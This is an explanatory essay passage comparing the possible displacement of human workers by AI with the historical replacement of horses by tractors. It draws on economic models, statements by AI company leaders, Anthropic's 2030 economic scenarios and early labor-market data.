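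When Korinek and Suh's slowest scenario includes a fixed resource that earns a tenth of all income, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after 25 years. This happens even though people never run out of tasks that only they can do, because too little capital can accumulate to make their work scarce.

In the version without a fixed resource, wages collapse only to the level they would have without automation, so it is less bleak than it sounds. That floor helps explain how another economist could reach a much more optimistic conclusion.

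### Restrepo's floor under wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also assumes AGI and compute that keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless there is more and more of it, or its value rises without limit. His examples are energy production, science and logistics. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or live performance, can stay at a fixed quantity without holding back growth.

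Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If some bottleneck work were left entirely to people, as comparative advantage might suggest, the fixed number of people would hold back everything else, so it would be worth using compute for that work too. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because it isn't worth the compute.

The compute needed to replace workers then determines the value of their labor. Suppose a machine would need 1,000 units of compute to do an hour of someone's work, and each unit could otherwise produce 2 cents of output. Hiring the person saves compute worth $20, so in bottleneck work competition brings the wage to $20 an hour. In supplementary work that has not been automated, the wage must be below the cost of the compute, or firms would automate the work.

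The labor share goes to zero because compute grows and the number of people doesn't. If the whole workforce can do the same work as 100 units of compute, labor earns half of all income when there are 100 units and 1 percent when there are 9,900. Pay per hour can be the same in both cases. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs at most about 10^18 operations a second, which makes roughly 10^28 for all of humanity. He also cites an estimate that the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54.

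He still finds that workers as a group earn more than before AGI. If 1 percent of them moved to a zone without AGI and produced as people used to, they would make 1 percent of the old output. If that were more than they earn outside the zone, moving there would raise total output, and in a competitive economy they would already have moved. Average wages outside must therefore be at least as high as the old ones.

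The argument holds only if the zone keeps all the resources it used to have. Restrepo acknowledges that it breaks down if production also requires other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete for them. In the invented economy above, the old way of producing yields 100 units on 100 plots, and those plots now rent for 320, so the zone would go bankrupt unless its members owned the land. Competition for finite resources is the main difference between his result and the Malthusian one. He replies that AI would also expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, wages and land rents together would still rise. In the example they rise from 60 to 340, but this helps only workers who own land or receive some of the rent.

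The comparison with life "before AGI" is also less reassuring than it seems, because Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute. In *Discussion*, a response to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that today's economy is already partly automated, and they consider workers' gains from moving to full automation "much less assured". Korinek and Suh's modeled wages fit both claims, since they fall by 85 percent from their peak but end no lower than they would be without machines. An average also hides individual losses. Restrepo finds that if better algorithms rather than more compute drive automation, people's pay drops suddenly when machines learn the last task their skill was good for.

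Thompson and colleagues question two more of Restrepo's assumptions. He assumes that workers earn the full value of what they add, but the owners of AI might become powerful enough to change the rules. He also assumes that compute will keep growing, but the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. Slower growth would delay the outcome, perhaps for a long time, and keep people in jobs that machines could do only at greater expense.

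### Worth something, but enough?

In *What About The Horses?*, the economist Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) gives three reasons why people should fare better than horses did. First, engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, whereas AI is much better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others, so there are gains from having each specialize. Second, people can use new technology and capital, while a horse can't drive a tractor. Third, people own the AI systems and will spend part of the proceeds on things that other people make.

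The first reason is not enough by itself. In Tim H.'s example, a tractor replaces five horses at plowing and ten at hauling. That makes it an imperfect substitute by Tabarrok's definition, yet the horse still costs more than it earns. Tabarrok grants that prices can fall faster than people's output rises. The second reason understates what horses could do with better equipment. A horse towing a canal boat could move about 50 times as much as one pulling a cart. That equipment stopped helping horses once an engine could pull the load instead, and equipment for people will stop helping them if AI can operate it more cheaply. The third reason is stronger, because people can receive and spend the profits from AI, while horses received none from tractors.

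Tabarrok was defending an earlier post, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*. Zvi Mowshowitz and Matthew Barnett, who both write about AI, had accepted the claim in its title but replied that labor might still be worth less than subsistence. He answers that investment and faster technological progress will raise wages, as they did while the human workforce multiplied. He admits that wages could stay low if good sites for factories run out, which is the land problem again. His worst case is humanlike robots that replace many workers without making the economy much richer.

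Brian Albrecht, another economist, asks what it would take for the demand for labor to disappear. His essay *You are not a horse* (2026), published in the newsletter Economic Forces, turns Leontief's own input-output method against the horse argument. A cup of coffee pays the barista, but also the roaster, the trucker, the farmer and whoever built the truck. For the demand for labor to reach zero, no purchase anywhere could include any human work at any stage. Suppose that AI takes over 85 percent of spending completely and that human work makes up at least 30 percent of the cost of the rest. Labor would still receive

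0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5 percent

of all spending. Albrecht has evidence that people will go on buying human work. Richer consumers have moved their spending toward services, which pay more of each dollar to workers. In one experiment, exclusivity raised the value of human-made art by 44 percent and of AI-made art by 21 percent. He also presents the economist Philip Trammell's counterargument, that AI will keep inventing new products to compete with human ones, much as original Coke's share of the soda market fell from half to under a fifth as other drinks appeared.

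Albrecht stresses that demand for labor can rise even as labor's share of income falls, if the economy grows fast enough. If that share drops from two-thirds to 4.5 percent, output has to grow almost fifteenfold to keep total wages where they are. That may happen, but in the invented economy output grew sixteenfold and workers' total pay still halved, because their share had fallen to 1.25 percent. Demand for horses also fell without ever reaching zero, and three million were left in 1960.

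## Do people at AI companies expect workers to be replaced as horses were?

Some do. Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, made the comparison in a talk in the summer of 2025 and posted it that December as an essay called *Horses*. He argued that machines improve steadily for a long time before suddenly overtaking the animals or people who do the same work. Engines improved for two centuries with little effect on the demand for horses, and then, he said, 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. He wrote in his own name, so the essay isn't a company forecast.

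Jones's evidence about people comes from his own job. He and other long-serving staff used to answer about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. Then Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Within six months, Jones was getting 80 percent fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month.

### Steady progress, sudden replacement

Chess, Jones's other example, shows how steady progress can look sudden. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A player rated 380 points below an opponent can expect to score about 10 percent, and a player rated 380 points above can expect about 90 percent. At 50 points a year, a program goes from 380 points below a strong player to 380 above in about 15 years, after decades in which strong players had no reason to worry about it. An employer who compares only costs will switch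 even faster, because the machine goes from costing more than a worker to costing less within a year.

This reasoning applies to one task at a time. Someone whose job contains twenty tasks may lose them at different times, and Jones acknowledges that answering questions was only part of his job. He also works at a company whose staff know Claude unusually well and can use it as soon as it improves, so six months is probably close to the fastest any workplace could make the change.

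His numbers weaken the common reassurance that cheaper output creates enough extra demand to keep people busy. If his colleagues' questions fell by the same 80 percent, people were still answering 800 a month and Claude had taken over 3,200. The other 27,000 or so questions Claude answered were ones nobody had been asking a colleague. Demand for answers grew more than sevenfold, but people supplied fewer of them than before.

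### How quickly the tractor won

Jones dates the collapse of the horse population too early. In 1950, the number of horses in America was about 70 percent below its peak, and in 1960 it was about 85 percent below. Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of pulling power on American farms show a similarly gradual decline.

| | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of pulling power | Animal power (million hp) |
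|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4% | 11% | 21.0 |
| 1930 | 14% | 40% | 16.5 |
| 1940 | 23% | 65% | 13.6 |
| 1950 | 47% | 88% | 7.7 |
| 1960 | 72% (1959) | 97% | 3.0 |

Animal power fell by 53 percent between 1930 and 1950. A fall of 86 percent took the whole forty years.

One reason for the delay was that early tractors could do only some of a horse's work. These huge machines could plow but could not weed between rows of growing crops, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. The McCormick-Deering Farmall, introduced in 1924, was the first general-purpose tractor that could do both. General-purpose tractors made up 38 percent of tractor sales in 1935 and 85 percent in 1940. Rubber tires, which Allis-Chalmers introduced on its new models in 1932, made tractors better at hauling, which horses had also done. With these few improvements, tractors took over most of the work that earlier models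 had left to horses.

Investment in horses fell much faster than the horse population. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising a colt. When that ratio fell, breeders raised fewer colts. By the mid-1920s, the main breeding states typically had less than a third as many licensed studs as ten years earlier, and in most years horses made up 15 to 30 percent of farmers' new pulling power. In 1931, the Department of Agriculture reported that breeders were producing half of the 1.3 million foals needed each year to maintain the population. The average horse or mule was about 9 years old in 1923 and over 12.5 in 1935.

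So Jones is right that the change was sudden, if that means the change in decisions about new horses. Breeders and farmers turned away from horses in about a decade, while the horses already in harness kept working. The equivalent for people would be a fall in the hiring of beginners while experienced staff kept their jobs. But young people keep looking for work even if employers don't want them, whereas breeders stopped producing horses that nobody would buy.

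### What company leaders expect

Since its early years, OpenAI has aimed to build machines that replace labor. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition sets a lower bar than the models of Korinek and Restrepo, in which AGI can do all such work. Under OpenAI's definition, comparative advantage could also still keep people employed.

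In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that comparative advantage would keep people relevant in the short term, but that AI would eventually become too broadly effective and too cheap for this to continue. A passage quoted in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) is also limited to the present: "today they can still contribute through comparative advantage".

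In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and some critics accused him of the lump of labor fallacy. In his January 2026 reply, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he first described how labor markets normally adjust. When machines do 90 percent of a job, workers can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent, and their pay may rise. When machines do nearly all of it, workers move to other jobs, as farm workers moved to factories. Amodei wrote that he would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following this path.

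His main reason is close to Leontief's. Farm machinery replaced a narrow set of human abilities, so displaced farmhands could do other work. AI covers so many mental abilities that it will also be good at the new jobs that would normally appear, which makes it "a general labor substitute for humans". If he is right, Acemoglu and Restrepo's assumption that people start with an advantage in new tasks no longer holds.

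Another reason Amodei gives is that AI companies quickly fix what their models do badly. People often keep work because a machine can't do all of it, but AI companies measure each model's weaknesses and train the next model on them. He reports that they fix most weaknesses quickly, often within a few months. Tractor makers took more than a decade to produce a machine that could do most of a horse's jobs, the Farmall, and persuade farmers to buy it. Amodei also fears that AI is advancing from lower to higher levels of ability across many occupations at once, which would hurt people who cannot easily improve their position by retraining.

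Amodei answers the argument from comparative advantage by saying that trade has costs. Suppose an hour of someone's work saves $20 of compute. If AI becomes a thousand times more efficient at that work and the price of compute stays the same, the hour saves only 2 cents. Explaining the task and checking the result would cost more than that, so nobody would hire the person, even though they still have a comparative advantage. But if the same progress makes compute more valuable in other uses, the saving shrinks less, which is why Restrepo can reach a more hopeful result.

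Amodei thinks moving into physical work would protect workers only briefly, because AI will speed up the development of robots. He is less certain about work that benefits from a human touch, but doubts there is enough of it to employ nearly everyone. "In the end AI will be able to do everything," he writes. He proposes progressive taxation, and suggests that companies might go on paying employees who no longer produce anything of economic value.

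Amodei also argues that democracy depends on the economy's need for the population, so people who lose their economic value may lose political influence too. Leontief did not have this worry and trusted voters to secure an income for people without work. Amodei's argument is a serious problem for anyone who relies on politics to make up for lost wages, although pensioners keep considerable political influence without working.

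Some of his public remarks have been less bleak. Fortune (2026) reported in May that he had cited the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper production raises total demand, to argue that jobs could survive. He then said that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and that the strain could cause "this big disruption".

OpenAI's leaders emphasize what they want more than what they predict. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026), the company's chief executive and chief scientist, write, "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want." They expect people to set direction, apply judgment and decide "what is worth doing". They also plan to build an automated AI researcher, and they think AI systems working with staff may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

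Farmers, not horses, always decided what was worth doing, so this is a real difference. But making those decisions doesn't take many people. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor had also saved the work of about 1.7 million farm workers, equal to 24 percent of those who remained. Altman and Pachocki do not explain how many people could earn a living by setting direction.

OpenAI takes a more practical approach in its AI Jobs Transition Framework, which covers 921 occupations and about 148 million American jobs. For each occupation, OpenAI asks whether AI can do a meaningful share of the tasks, whether a person is still central to the work, and whether lower prices would raise demand enough to absorb the gain in productivity. A horse pulling freight to a Victorian railway station would have passed the last two tests, but more freight would not have helped it once trucks could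 make the same trip. Growing demand protects workers only while they are still needed to provide the service, and the framework cannot show how long that will be.

OpenAI has also prepared for a worse outcome. Its policy proposals in April included a public wealth fund and fast-response safety-net programs, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Like the Alaskan dividend, these would protect incomes and leave wages to the market.

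Both companies have an interest in what they predict. Predicting that AI will do all work suggests an enormous market for it, while promising that people will stay in charge may calm customers and regulators. The companies' leaders also see new models before anyone else does, but neither their interests nor their early access shows whether they are right about wages.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

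The most detailed analysis from an AI company is more cautious than Amodei. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, models the American economy up to 2030. Jones here is the economist Charles I. Jones, not the author of *Horses*. Korinek was already on Anthropic's economic advisory council when Sablik interviewed him for the Richmond Fed in 2025, and he now works on economics at the company. Restrepo has a looser connection. He and Acemoglu commented on a draft, and Anthropic says in *What will our economic future look like?* that it did not ask reviewers to endorse the conclusions.

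The model divides workers into two groups and assumes AI can affect only those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), who make up about 62 percent. The share of all work done with AI is the share of tasks AI can handle multiplied by how often people use it for them. In mid-2026 that was 0.14 × 0.10, or 1.4 percent. The scenarios differ in how fast this share grows, how much AI raises productivity, how often it works without a person, and how many new tasks appear for people. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

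| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
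| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Amodei's expectations fall toward the right of this table. He has suggested that growth of 10 to 20 percent a year may be possible, and in the extreme scenario the economy is growing by 15 percent a year in 2030. If a quarter of white-collar jobs are entry-level, losing half of them would reduce cognitive employment by 12.5 percent, which is between the reductions of 3.9 percent in the substantial scenario and 21.5 percent in the extreme one.

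In the extreme scenario, the economy is about a third larger than it would have been without AI, and labor receives 45 percent of it. Workers as a group therefore earn about what they would have earned without AI (0.452 × 1.324 ≈ 0.60, labor's share without AI), and the owners of capital receive nearly all the extra output. To make up the cognitive workers' losses, the government would have to pay them about 9 percent of GDP, close to what it spends on Social Security and Medicare together. Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for transfers on that scale in response to technological change.

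The average wage is higher than it would be without AI in all three scenarios, but this depends on how readily investors supply more capital. When Korinek and colleagues make capital much harder to expand, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9 percent lower instead of 10 percent higher. Cognitive workers can lose pay or lose their jobs, much as Leontief's farmer could cut the horse's oats or get rid of the horse. If their wages adjust freely, their pay falls 42 percent below what it would be without AI, and only 2.6 percent of them are unemployed.

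Electricians, builders and other workers outside the cognitive occupations do so well partly because cheap mental work increases the demand for physical work. Faster designs and permits, for instance, lead to more construction. Korinek and colleagues also assume that displaced office workers need time to find jobs in other occupations, which supports the wages of workers already there because competition builds up slowly. Horses, by contrast, needed no retraining to work on another farm. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but the price of a horse had already halved since 1920. Olmstead and Rhode attribute part of this fall to animals displaced from northern farms and cities, and found that Caterpillar dealers in California shipped the horses they took in trade to the South. If office workers changed occupations faster, fewer of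 them would be unemployed, but electricians would gain less.

None of the scenarios fully tests the horse argument. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why the scenarios stop at 2030. Even in the extreme case, people do 70 percent of the work without AI, and 38 percent of workers start out in occupations it cannot enter. The 34 percent gain in other wages is what one would expect while machines can do only half of what people do, but it doesn't show what would happen once robots could wire a house. Anthropic also reports that its reviewers disagreed. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, some thought the modest one understated effects already visible, and some doubted that the exposed occupations would shrink at all.

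### What the labor market shows so far

If workers are replaced as horses were, the young should be affected first. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for this effect in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. The estimate was 16 percent in a revised version that November. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it, and pay changed little.

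Critics pointed out that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and that technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, both of which would have hurt young programmers even without AI. The decline also began when few companies were making much use of AI. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they left out technology firms and compared workers within the same company. This makes a general slump in technology a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out other reasons for firms to stop hiring beginners. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations across the economy was not changing unusually fast. Both findings can be true, since workers under 26 in occupations exposed to AI are a small part of the labor force.

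Economy-wide figures show no mass replacement. In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues called AI's effects on the labor market so far "relatively muted", although AI use had grown rapidly. They consider the evidence on starting wages in occupations exposed to AI mixed. The effects may be small partly because AI still does little of the work. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used it, and only for a few of their tasks.

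Small effects in 2026 would fit either a modest outcome or the early stage of an extreme one, because all three scenarios start from the same point and barely separate before 2028. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek said that the next year or two would show how rapidly AI's abilities, use and effects on productivity were growing. Hiring of young workers is likely to be a better early sign than total employment. Breeders were already cutting back by 1918, when the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked.
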